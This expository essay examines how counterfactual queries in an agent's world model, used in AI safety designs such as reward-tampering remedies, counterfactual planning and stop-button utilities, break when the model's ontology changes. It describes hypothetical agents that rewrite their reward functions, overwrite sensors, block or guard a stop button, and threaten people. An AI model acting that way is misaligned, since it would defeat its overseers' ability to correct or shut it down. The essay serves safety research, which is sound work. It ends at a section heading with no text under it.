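# Counterfactual queries stated in an agent's own world model, and what happens to them when the model changes

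## Counterfactual queries and the models they are written in

A counterfactual query is a question about what would have happened if some variable or event had been different, such as "What would the owner have asked for if the robot had stayed switched off?" An artificial agent uses the answer to choose its actions. AI safety researchers have proposed such queries as a way to keep an agent from tampering with its instructions, because a robot that acts on what its owner would have asked for gains nothing by pressuring the owner now. The agent works out the answer using its own model of the world, and the query refers to parts of that model. If the agent later learns a better model, those parts may have changed or disappeared, which leaves it unclear what the agent should compute.

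### World models and ontologies

An agent's world model is its internal account of how the world works, which it uses to predict and plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term broadly for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model need not cover everything, and different models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful.

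Some agents have a separate world model. Others learn only a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has seen, but these probably have a world model too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise across multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm that extracts an approximate model from the policy alone. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that are partly hidden and partly random. It also makes weaker assumptions about the agent and improves the estimate, with error shrinking like log n / n rather than 1/√n for goals that need planning of depth n. The original algorithm recovers a transition function, which gives the probability of moving from one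 state to another after a given action. A safety designer needs more than that, because these probabilities don't specify what the owner wants.

The thing the owner wants is a latent variable, which a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die of unknown bias. The bias can't be observed directly, yet it accounts for everything the rolls have in common. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that human world models consist mostly of latents. People infer trees and cars from the light that reaches their eyes, and even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Some latents correspond to nothing in the world. For example, a person may sincerely care about the happiness of ghosts, but a machine trying to help would have nothing real to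 act on.

Observations do not determine which latents a model should have. Wentworth and Lorell start from a point they credit to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with radically different internal structures. They add that in practice people and neural networks often converge on similar concepts, though this convergence is not guaranteed by default.

A world model's ontology is the set of variables and kinds of thing that make it up. In an ontology shift, the variables themselves change, not only their estimated values. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. If the agent finds the region colder than it thought, it revises an estimate. If it replaces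 classical physics with quantum physics, it has a worse problem, because atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and the new model may not include them. De Blanc writes about goals, but the same problem applies to queries, which are also expressions over the model's variables.

De Blanc objects to forbidding such shifts because an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. Demski and Garrabrant give a deeper reason not to forbid them in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world and cannot hold a full and accurate model of it, so the true world is not among its hypotheses. Any model it has is wrong somewhere, and correcting it may require new variables. Designers could instead state the goal or query in terms of raw sensor readings, which remain defined under any change of model. De Blanc rejects this for goals because designers care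 about what happens outside the machine, and sensor readings are only a proxy for that, which the agent may manipulate.

### How to compute a counterfactual

The standard method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sets it out briefly in *Structural counterfactuals* (2013). A structural causal model has a set of background variables, U, whose causes lie outside the model, and a set of variables, V, whose values the model determines. Each variable in V has a function that gives its value from the values of the other variables. Given these functions, a probability distribution over U determines one over V.

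The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a homely example, a gas grill with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 0 or 1. Suppose a cook sees only that the steak came out well done, and wonders how it would have turned out on a low flame. Pearl's procedure answers this in three steps.

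1. Infer the background conditions from the evidence (Pearl's word is abduction). Well done is 3, and only 3 × 1 makes 3, so the flame was high and the meat was on the grill. By the same arithmetic someone had pressed the igniter, connected the gas and turned the knob to 3.
2. Intervene. The cook strikes out the equation for Flame and writes Flame = 1 in its place. The gas level stays at 3.
3. Predict. The remaining equations now give Meat cooked = 1 × 1 = 1, so the steak would have been rare.

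When the background is uncertain, the first step yields a probability distribution over U given the evidence, and the last step yields a probability for the outcome. The middle step is an intervention, written do(X=x), which sets a variable to a value from outside the model and cuts it off from its usual causes. Learning that the flame was low would be evidence about the knob, but setting the flame low is not evidence about anything upstream. Pearl illustrates this difference with two sentences about Kennedy's assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". A listener evaluating the first sentence takes Kennedy's death as given and infers another killer. For the second, the listener imagines returning to before the shooting and stopping Oswald, which leaves open whether Kennedy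 dies.

All three steps refer to the variables of one model. Abduction requires the model's background variables, a distribution over them, and the functions that connect them to the evidence. Intervention requires an equation to remove, and a model of the same grill that tracked only the heat at each point of the grate would have no equation for Flame. Prediction requires functions that carry the change forward to the outcome, which must also be a variable. Pearl describes the procedure as operations on a model of an agent's beliefs. Even basic causal facts depend on which variables the model includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one variable may be a direct cause of another relative to one set of variables, but an indirect cause once an intermediate variable is added.

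The truth of a counterfactual can also depend on something the equations do not show. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald imagines a pigeon called Alice that pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory whose paint chips are all either scarlet or cyan. The model has one variable for whether a chip is red and another for whether Alice pecks. "If the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true if the factory's range of colours is held fixed, because any red chip in the yard would be scarlet. If the chip can be any physically possible colour, the sentence is false, though neither the model nor the bird has changed. Setting the variable to "red" does not specify the shade, so something outside the model has to.

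None of this makes counterfactuals arbitrary. Once people agree on the variables and on how to set and measure each one, different experimenters who make the same intervention will find the same distribution of results. These matching results depend on the agreement about variables, which an ontology shift undoes.

### Four readings of "if things had been different"

Even with the model fixed, an instruction to suppose something false can have several meanings. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes four in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, using a murder trial. RM is accused of killing Tybalt. A journalist testifying at the trial blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang, and the judge tells the jury to act as if RM had not. In the jury's causal model, taking part in the brawl makes bad character nearly certain, and bad character makes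 guilt nearly certain. The model also links the brawl to what the journalist and the judge said, with a probability of 99.9%.

On the *causal* reading, the jury cuts the brawl off from its causes and sets it to false, as Pearl's do operation requires. But the jurors still remember hearing the journalist mention a brawl, and the best remaining explanation may be a conspiracy to frame RM. Since framing a guilty man would not take a conspiracy, RM now looks innocent, which is not what the judge meant. This happens because Armstrong's jurors keep their observations in force after the intervention. Pearl's three steps use the evidence only in the first, so if the brawl was what prompted the journalist to speak, the journalist would have kept quiet. Either way, this reading takes the direction of the arrows from the model, and that direction can be a matter of choice. Suppose RM has a Montague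 tattoo and every Montague was in the brawl. The arrow could run from membership to the brawl, if members went because they belonged to the gang, or from the brawl to membership, if the brawl was their initiation. Cutting the arrows into the brawl has different effects in the two cases.

The *evidential* reading cuts no links in the model. The jury treats "no brawl" as news and updates every other belief to fit, about causes as well as effects. The conspiracy remains, and the jury must now explain the tattoo as well, perhaps by supposing that a tattooist works on people in their sleep. The jury draws on all the model's correlations, including those that lead to very odd conclusions.

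A *closest-world* reading lets the jury set aside some of its observations. The jury imagines a world as near as possible to the real one in which RM stayed out of the brawl, nobody mentioned it and RM has no tattoo. That world is false but ordinary, so conspiracies remain as unlikely as before. This reading requires a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for later work. Since the worlds are assignments of values to the model's variables, the measure also depends on the ontology.

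Sometimes the supposition contradicts too much of what the reasoner knows for that to work. A juror who grew up with RM, watched the planning and saw the fight would have to deny half a lifetime of experience. Armstrong compares this juror to a palaeontologist asked to suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, when everything the palaeontologist has studied points to 66 million. On the *closest-model* reading, the expert reasons with the nearest model that lacks the expertise. For the juror, this is the model of a generic juror judging a generic defendant. This reading requires the most of the reasoner, who needs a stock of alternative models, a way to compare them, and a grasp of why someone posed the question, because the purpose determines which model is the right substitute. It is also the only one of Armstrong's readings in which the reasoner deliberately changes models.

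### The assistant and the tea

For example, a household assistant's world model might contain a preference node P, which is 1 if the human wants tea and 0 if not. An arrow leads from P to a variable A, which is 1 if the human accepts a cup. The probability of acceptance is 0.8 if P=1 and 0.2 if P=0, because someone who wants tea may be about to leave, and someone who doesn't may accept a cup to be polite. The designers give the assistant the query "How probable is it that the human would accept tea if P were set to 1?" and a rule to serve tea when the answer is at least 0.6.

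In this model P and A have no hidden common causes, which makes the sum easy. Pearl's general formula for the effect of an intervention averages over whatever other variables need adjusting for:

Pr(A=1 | do(P=1)) = Σₛ Pr(A=1 | P=1, S=s) Pr(S=s)

With nothing to adjust for, the right-hand side reduces to Pr(A=1 | P=1), so do(P=1) gives 0.8 and the assistant serves tea. The causal and evidential readings agree in a model this small. They would differ if, for example, a cold kitchen made people both want tea and accept anything hot. Part of the 0.8 would then be due to the cold, and setting P alone would probably give a lower figure.

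The 0.8 is a forecast for an afternoon about which the assistant knows nothing else. A question about a particular past afternoon is harder. Suppose that yesterday the human did not want tea and refused it. Would the human have accepted if P had been 1? Let a background variable U, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, measure how busy the human was, and let the human accept when U is below 0.8 if P=1, and below 0.2 if P=0. Since the human refused, U was between 0.2 and 1. The human would have accepted with P=1 if U was below 0.8, so the answer is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Now give the model two independent background variables instead, one that matters only when the human wants tea and one that matters only when the human does not. The refusal then provides no information about the other case, and the answer is 0.8. No experiment could distinguish these two models, because nobody can rerun yesterday.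 Pearl makes the same point about patients, whom doctors cannot test both with and without a treatment. The assistant would bring tea under either model, since both figures exceed 0.6, but the answer to a query can depend on parts of the model that no data can determine, even when the ontology does not change.

### Keeping the query out of the agent's reach

The designers set P from outside, rather than having the assistant go by the human's mood on the day, because the assistant might change that mood. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate this hazard in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* with a child who asks a parent which career to follow. The child gets a reward of 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. They call a learning process riggable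 if the agent's behaviour shifts what it can expect to learn about its own goal. In an uninfluenceable process, the goal depends on the environment alone, and the agent's actions can only reveal it.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid with both parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The ordinary agent learned never to ask. Without asking, it considered banking and medicine equally likely to be its proper goal, so it went straight for the money, which was worth 4.9 by its own estimate and −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. Another agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default route to her. It went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

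The counterfactual protects the second agent, for a reason Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an example. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. If the instruction refers instead to what someone would have written had the designers never turned the agent on, the agent may still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, bases an approach to agent design on counterfactuals of this sort.

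Armstrong and colleagues admit in their conclusion that this protection has a condition. If the learning process is "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent", which they say is far beyond the scope of their paper. The agent with the envelope cannot alter what would have been in it, but it must still identify the envelope, the writing and its own switching-on in whatever model it has by then. Similarly, nothing the assistant does to the human's wants will change the 0.8 as long as the assistant keeps the model with P in it.

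When the assistant adopts a new model, the query can fail in three ways. In *splitting*, P corresponds to several new variables that can change separately, so do(P=1) no longer determines what to set. In *loss of counterpart*, nothing in the new model plays P's role, so there is no equation to remove. In *redefinition*, the assistant's own choices affect which part of the new model counts as P. The assistant then regains the influence that the counterfactual removed, because its choices affect what the query means.

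One response is to look for variables that would still exist after the model changes. Another is to define the query in terms of something outside the agent's learned concepts, such as a program, a stored file or a random event. For example, Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015) defines the counterfactual on a chance event that the agent cannot affect.

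## Safety designs that rely on a counterfactual about a model variable

The tea assistant is a simplified version of designs that AI safety researchers have worked out in detail. In most of them, the agent's objective depends on a variable that its actions cannot influence, at least in the imagined world where the agent plans. All of them require the agent's model to contain the right variable.

### Utility computed from a learned model

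An early form of the idea was a response to a problem with sensors. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent overwrite its own observations, and argued that several kinds of agent whose utility depends only on observations would choose to use it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent instead infer a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then compute utility from the states of that model. Hibbard compares this to an owner's concern for dogs in the kitchen. The owner can't see or hear them, but judges from a mental model that they are resting and reasonably happy.

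Let h be the history of actions and observations, and let q₀ be the program that best explains h, with a bonus for short programs. This program has internal states z that the agent may not observe, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z), summed over all z

The formula is a query about the actual world rather than a counterfactual, but it depends on the learned model in the same way.

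A designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function can't refer to the model's variables by name. In Hibbard's proposal, the designer writes a specification, such as a description, a photograph or a recording, and an algorithm later matches it to a structure in the model. In his worked example, the environment has three on/off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on at the previous step, and otherwise turns off, but 1% of the time this result is flipped. The agent has one sensor for s and one for v, and can overwrite both. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches r, which neither sensor observes.

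Nobody tells the agent about r, but it finds that when it leaves the two sensors alone, they usually go through a repeating sequence of seven readings. Two on/off variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in a sequence of seven, so the shortest model that fits the data has a third variable. The specification picks out that variable, which gives the agent a reason to leave its sensors alone. Because of the 1% flips, an old estimate of r becomes less reliable with time, and the agent can refresh it only by watching s and v. In a second example, where utility depends on a variable that the agent can observe, overwriting the sensor would cut average utility from 0.875 to 0.5.

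Hibbard presents these as examples, not a general proof, and notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would no longer need to observe anything. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that computing utility from states is no guarantee against such tampering, and that some utility functions may assign high utility to self-delusion itself.

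For an agent that keeps learning, the weak point is matching the specification to a variable in the model. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match no variable or several, and that the match may change as the model does. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case something matches later. Hibbard also proves that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. This protects the wording of the utility function but not the model, so an agent could keep Hibbard's example, "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", forever while further learning attached "healthy" to a different part of the model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related but milder point that any utility function computed from the learned model is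 only approximate, because the model is.

### The user's reward function as a latent variable

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for which variables an agent may have a reason to influence. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that show decisions as squares, rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. Solid arrows show causal influence, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. An agent can want to influence a variable as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through the variable, to a reward. Such a path shows that the incentive is possible, but doesn't prove that it exists. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the only reason to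 influence the variable is to make it more informative.

The running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects the function to +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. Two other tiles hold these values, and the agent can switch each value between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the agent's first action to the next reward function, and another runs from that function to the reward.

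One remedy is to make the agent pursue the user's intended reward function, Θ*, which it has to infer from data the user provides, such as instructions or corrections. In the diagram for this design, arrows run from Θ* to every reward and to the data, but no arrow enters Θ*, so the agent cannot tamper with it. The agent's actions affect the next state of the world and the next piece of data, and the data inform later actions. Since the data affect reward only through those later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to learn more about Θ*. In the grid, an agent that knows the user's correction is trustworthy goes straight to the user. Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to learn more can still be harmful, since an agent might forcibly interrogate the user.

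The result requires three assumptions, each corresponding to a missing arrow: the data have no direct effect on the state of the world, Θ* carries no information about how the world changes, and rewards do not depend on the data.

This design takes the meaning of Θ* for granted. Nobody ever observes Θ* or the rewards computed from it, so the agent can't learn from experience how Θ* relates to what the user does. The designer has to specify that relationship, as the probability of each piece of data given Θ*, the state and the action. Everitt and colleagues note that designers commonly assume the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the intended task, and warn that this assumption leads to wrong inferences from data the agent has tampered with. In the tea example, the designer would supply the figures 0.8 and 0.2 that connect P to accepting a cup. Those figures apply only to one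 model, so if the assistant starts describing the kitchen and its occupant with new variables, it needs new probabilities connecting those variables to P, which it can't learn from data.

### Feedback the user would have given

The second remedy works like the default route in the example of the two parents. The agent pursues the reward function that it would have ended up with under some fixed, safe policy. The diagram has two copies of nearly every variable, an actual copy in which the agent chooses the actions and a counterfactual copy in which the safe policy chooses them, with its own states and sequence of reward functions. Each reward depends on the actual state and the counterfactual reward function. Because the agent's real actions have no path to the counterfactual reward function, the agent can only try to find out what that function would have been.

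Everitt and colleagues' pseudocode closely follows Pearl's three steps. The agent infers Θ* from the history, replaces its own policy with the safe one, and predicts which reward functions the user would then have installed. In the grid, an agent following the safe policy would walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this would have led the user to install a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

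According to Everitt and colleagues, this design does not need a hand-written link between Θ* and the data. The agent can observe an installed reward function, so it can learn how users change such functions, as long as the causes are stable and work in the same way in both copies. However, their pseudocode still requires the designer to supply a probability distribution over Θ*. Another drawback is that the agent may ignore a user's correction if it would not have come up under the safe policy.

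This design depends on treating some part of the world as "the reward function" and some event as "the user changes it". Everitt and colleagues write that nobody can tell from an ordinary description of the environment whether tampering has occurred, because this depends on which part the designer has interpreted as the reward function. In the grid, two tiles are labelled as the reward function. A model that an agent has learned contains no such labels, and after a change of model somebody would have to find the right part again.

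### Reward computed from the agent's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues also develop Hibbard's proposal as a defence against agents that feed false inputs to a reward function. The reward function receives the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that the agent uses for prediction. Observations matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate.

A belief state is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the predictive model that produced it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues with two possible states of the world, one model represents 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models, a fixed reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world hasn't changed. Suppose the tea assistant's reward for serving tea is the first number in its belief state, which is the probability that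 the human wants tea. If retraining swaps the order of the numbers, the assistant gets the most reward by serving people who don't want tea. This is about the mildest change of model possible, since both models have the same two states and assign them the same probabilities.

An agent that considers how its later selves will choose may try to keep them pursuing the same objective. It could do this by preserving its predictive model, or by letting the model change and adjusting the reward function to match. Designers can instead build an agent that plans as if it would always use its present model. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future models, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

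They conclude that belief states then remain interpretable, at least in principle, because the agent does not tamper with the model that gives them meaning. However, they also note that further training can change the model, which the agent's restraint does not prevent. After each such change, somebody must check that the reward function still interprets the new belief states correctly.

### Planning in a deliberately false world

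Holtman draws two diagrams for each agent. The learning world contains the agent, its real environment and its growing record of observations. From this record, a machine learning system produces a function L that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planning world starts from the current state. There, L predicts what would follow from each course of action, and a reward function R scores the results. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. The planning world need not match the learning world, so a designer can deliberately make it inaccurate where that is useful.

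In Holtman's emergency stop button design, a function stop_pressed(s) returns true if someone is pressing the button in state s of the environment. Once it returns true, the agent switches to a stopped mode and does nothing from then on. The planning world has no stopped mode, so a press there has no effect on what the agent can do. The agent therefore plans as if it would keep running after a press, and sees no direct benefit in guarding the button. Holtman adds two automatic stops, one after a set time and one if the agent's expected utility in the planning world rises above a limit, which would suggest that the agent had become too powerful.

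Indirect incentives to block the stop button remain. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips and considers threatening people until they help. People are more likely to give in if they can't reach the stop button, and an accurate planning world will reflect this, so the agent may block the button first.

Another of Holtman's agents has a terminal that lets its operators replace its reward function. In the unsafe version, the agent can spend a step either making 10 paperclips or typing in a function that gives a reward of 10^10,000 for each later step, and it chooses the new function. The safer version scores every future step in the planning world with the function that is on the terminal now, so the agent gains nothing by typing in a new one. But the protected variable is only the digital signal that reaches the agent's processor. The terminal is part of the ordinary environment,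 and the agent may still have an incentive to use it as scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping a supply of scrap metal closer to the factory.

Both stop_pressed and R take a state as their input, so whoever writes them must know what form a state will have. For most of the paper, Holtman assumes that states in the planning world have the same data type as states of the real environment. A later part of the paper, on agents that see only some of their surroundings, drops this assumption as unrealistic. Such an agent knows the world only through its sensors, and the designers of its learning system will usually store states in some compact format of their own. Holtman therefore introduces two functions. The first, sr, extracts the sensor readings from a real state, and the second, srp, extracts similar readings from a state in the planning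 world. The learned model is acceptable if the two agree about the present state and about the next one, for every state and every action:

P(sr(real state) ≈ srp(planned state)) = 1

R then works on the readings that srp extracts, and the rest of the model can be almost a black box.

This lets the planning world use a different representation from the real one, but the designer of the learning system has to write srp for that representation. Holtman gives no procedure for replacing srp if the agent adopts a new format while running. Such a change affects the function stop_pressed less, because the agent applies it to the real environment rather than the planning world. A wire from the button to the processor could implement stop_pressed under any world model.

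The requirement also has to hold for actions the agent has never tried. Holtman describes a model that stores every past observation in a table and ignores the action being considered. It would fit the past observations perfectly and be useless for planning. A learning system therefore needs a criterion besides fit, usually a preference for compact models, and Holtman expects random exploration to help.

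Tying R to sensor readings brings back the problem that Hibbard wanted to avoid. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to a register in the processor. The agent can raise the number by making paperclips, by altering the sensor or by altering the processor. Holtman proposes several defences, including capping the reward for each step, say at 5,000 paperclips, and surrounding the sensor and the processor with alarms. The penalty for triggering an alarm is set at 200 times the most the agent could gain by tampering. Even if a plan has a 99% chance of evading the alarms, the remaining 1% carries an expected penalty of twice the maximum gain, so the agent expects to lose by tampering.

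Holtman also considers a transparent model in which a state is a list of physical objects, from electrons to apples, with their positions. A function could search this list for objects that should not be near the processor, which would add a second check to the physical alarms, though misleading sensor input could still produce a false list. The check also works only while the model describes the world as objects with positions. The designer has to choose between sensor readings, which remain usable when the model changes but are easier to fake, and objects, which are closer to what people care about but depend on the model's ontology.

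### A counterfactual about what people want

Holtman's button is a physical thing that sends a signal. The forum post *Stop button* instead applies the counterfactual to the people who might press it. Let B measure whether someone presses the button and the AI shuts down, and let V be whatever the AI would otherwise maximise. The proposed utility adds the value of B in a world where a human tries to press the button to the value of V in a world where nobody does:

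U = B(someone tries) + V(nobody tries)

To calculate this, the AI simulates the future with its own model while constantly resetting one variable, "human wants to press the button", to the required value. Frightening or flattering people gains the AI nothing, because their wishes are fixed in both simulations. Destroying the button would lower the first term, and pressing it without being asked would lower the second. The AI therefore has a positive reason to keep the button working, which makes the design stronger than Holtman's in this respect. According to the post, the design also has several side effects. The AI may monitor people obsessively for signs that they want to stop it, and it has no reason to make sure that machines it has built or started also stop.

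The post's design requires a model modular enough for someone to identify a variable for wanting to press the button. The post suggests training one model of physics and another of human behaviour, connected only through people's bodies, so that designers could swap in a different model of the person. This would build the division between people and physics into the ontology from the start, but it might not be enough for other variables. For example, the post discusses a similar counterfactual in which everyone trusts the AI, and suggests that trust would be much harder to define than trying to press a button. A follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, proposes rewarding an AI for a causal connection between what humans want and what happens, to give people richer control than an on/off switch. That would require the model to represent people's wants in general.

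A commenter on the original post asked why the AI should respond to ordinary wishes, since real people would want to stop it because of something it had done, whereas the utility function refers to wishes set by an intervention. The post's author replied that the AI has no special way to detect interventions. It would learn its behaviour in simulations with both ordinary wishes and wishes set by intervention, and would have to go by what it observed.

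The commenter then raised a deeper objection. In those simulations, people's wish to stop the AI never depends on what the AI does. A capable AI would notice that physics explains everything except some strange force acting on human brains, and its objective would come to depend on which way that force was set. Once deployed, it would find that people's wish to stop it does depend on its behaviour. The force would not be set either way, so the variable its utility depends on would appear not to exist. Good behaviour in training would therefore be poor evidence of what the AI would do after deployment.

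The author accepted that the original argument had underestimated this problem, but doubted that it would matter much for a stop button. An AI that shuts down soon after people try to stop it spends little time in unfamiliar conditions. This reply holds only if the AI still recognises the attempt as an attempt to stop it, which is the point in dispute.

### What the results establish

These designs aim to make an agent indifferent to a variable, a property that Holtman defines exactly. Suppose an arbitrary probability distribution D replaces whatever normally determines a variable X in the diagram of a planning world. The agent is indifferent to X if its expected utility is the same for every D. If no path runs from a decision through X to a reward, an agent whose decisions affect X is guaranteed to be indifferent to X. The tea assistant is indifferent in this sense to what the human actually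 wants this afternoon, because its query sets P to 1 whatever D is.

The guarantee covers every distribution over one variable, but only within one diagram. If the assistant adopts a model with no P in it, the proof doesn't apply, because that model is a different diagram and not another value of D.

Everitt and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, because their analysis of beliefs includes the predictive model as a variable in the diagram. But their result covers whether the agent has an incentive to change its model, not what the reward function will refer to once the model has changed. It also requires the reward function to interpret the belief states accurately. They describe their principles as robust to any increase in the agent's capability, but a more capable agent will probably also learn better models, which would make this condition harder to meet.

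For designs that fix a reward function, a terminal signal or a human wish, the proofs and arguments support the claim that the agent gains nothing by manipulating the variable, except perhaps information, if three conditions hold. The agent's current model must contain the variable, the variable must stand for what the designers meant, and no path may run from the agent's decisions through the variable to the reward. The diagrams establish only the third condition. The designers have to ensure the other two, and an ontology shift can undo both even if the agent never tries to tamper with anything.

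## What happens to a query when its variable splits

### Two kinds of cholesterol

Doctors once treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as a single cause of heart disease. Experimenters put patients on diets that raised or lowered the total, but higher cholesterol led to more heart disease in some studies and less in others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) attributes the conflict to the total being a sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart.

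Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this case with invented numbers. HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL, so setting total cholesterol to medium could result in either probability. The example's numbers imply a rate of about 0.48 without intervention, which means the same instruction could greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable leaves the values of its underlying causes open.

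They consider answering a question about such a manipulation by reporting the whole range of effects, averaging over the underlying variables using prior probabilities, or saying "can't tell". An ordinary randomised trial would instead give a single figure, which would be misleading if presented as the only one. If every patient took a drug that happened to raise HDL, the trial would give 0.1, and its data would not show that a different drug might have led to 0.8. An agent that learns from its own experiments could make the same mistake.

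Whether a query still has a definite answer after its variable splits depends on the outcome in question. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and its probability at a medium total is 0.3 however the doctor reaches it. But another illness in the example depends on HDL alone, so the effect on that illness remains ambiguous.

The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman made a similar objection in 2008 to studies of obesity and mortality. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less or falling ill, and these affect lifespan differently. According to Pearl's reply, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Hernán and Taubman imply that the medical costs of obesity are an undefined notion, and that researchers should study things people can manipulate, such as lifestyle or soda consumption. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes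 some philosophers and statisticians as adopting a general rule of studying a variable's effect on an outcome only if there is a well-defined intervention on that variable with respect to the outcome.

Pearl disagrees, arguing that obesity has an effect of its own whether or not anyone can change it without side effects, though researchers must allow for the side effects of practical ways of changing weight. This defence is reasonable when the complications come from the method of intervening, but it doesn't help with cholesterol. HDL and LDL are components of total cholesterol, so a doctor can't set the total without also setting the amount of each.

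### Two ways of wanting tea

The tea assistant's preference node can split in the same way. Suppose the assistant learns a more detailed model of its human, with variables C for craving tea and J for a considered judgement in favour of a cup. Either is enough to count as wanting tea in the old model. The abstraction map, which gives the old variable's value for each state of the new model, is therefore P=1 if C=1 or J=1, and P=0 otherwise.

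| State of the human | Old value of P | Share of past afternoons with P=1 | Probability of accepting tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving and judgement | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Craving only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Judgement only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0 | – | 0.2 |

The old model was accurate as a summary of the past:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.8

If the assistant only observes that P=1 on a typical afternoon, 0.8 is still the right forecast. But the query is about what would happen if something set P to 1, and the new model allows three ways to do that. Setting both variables to 1 gives 0.9, setting only craving to 1 gives 0.5, and setting only judgement to 1 gives 0.7. Only 0.5 is below the 0.6 threshold for serving tea, so the assistant's action now depends on which intervention the query refers to. The query do(P=0) still has a single answer, 0.2, because only one state of the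 new model corresponds to P=0.

Questions about a particular afternoon split too. For the afternoon when the human refused tea, the version of the old model with a single uniform variable U for busyness gave 0.75. If the human in the new model accepts whenever U is below the probability in the table, the refusal means that U was at least 0.2. The human would have accepted with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 given both craving and judgement, 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 given craving alone, and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 given judgement alone. The average of these, weighted by the past share of each case, is the old 0.75.

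This list is incomplete, since an intervention could also create a craving and leave the human's judgement to its usual causes. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), which concerns treatments that are totals of several components, points out that researchers must specify both the components' values and whether the intervention cuts the components off from their causes or only forces them to add up correctly. If the human wants tea on half of all afternoons, the table implies that judgement favours it on 40% of them. Creating a craving without affecting judgement would then give 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

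After the split, do(P=1) amounts to an instruction to give the human a craving, a favourable judgement, or both. Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* explains that the standard method can't evaluate such an instruction, because the do operator needs a definite value and the "or" leaves the value open. Answering the query requires specifying how likely each option would be under the intervention, and these probabilities may have nothing to do with how often each option occurred before.

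### The consistency condition

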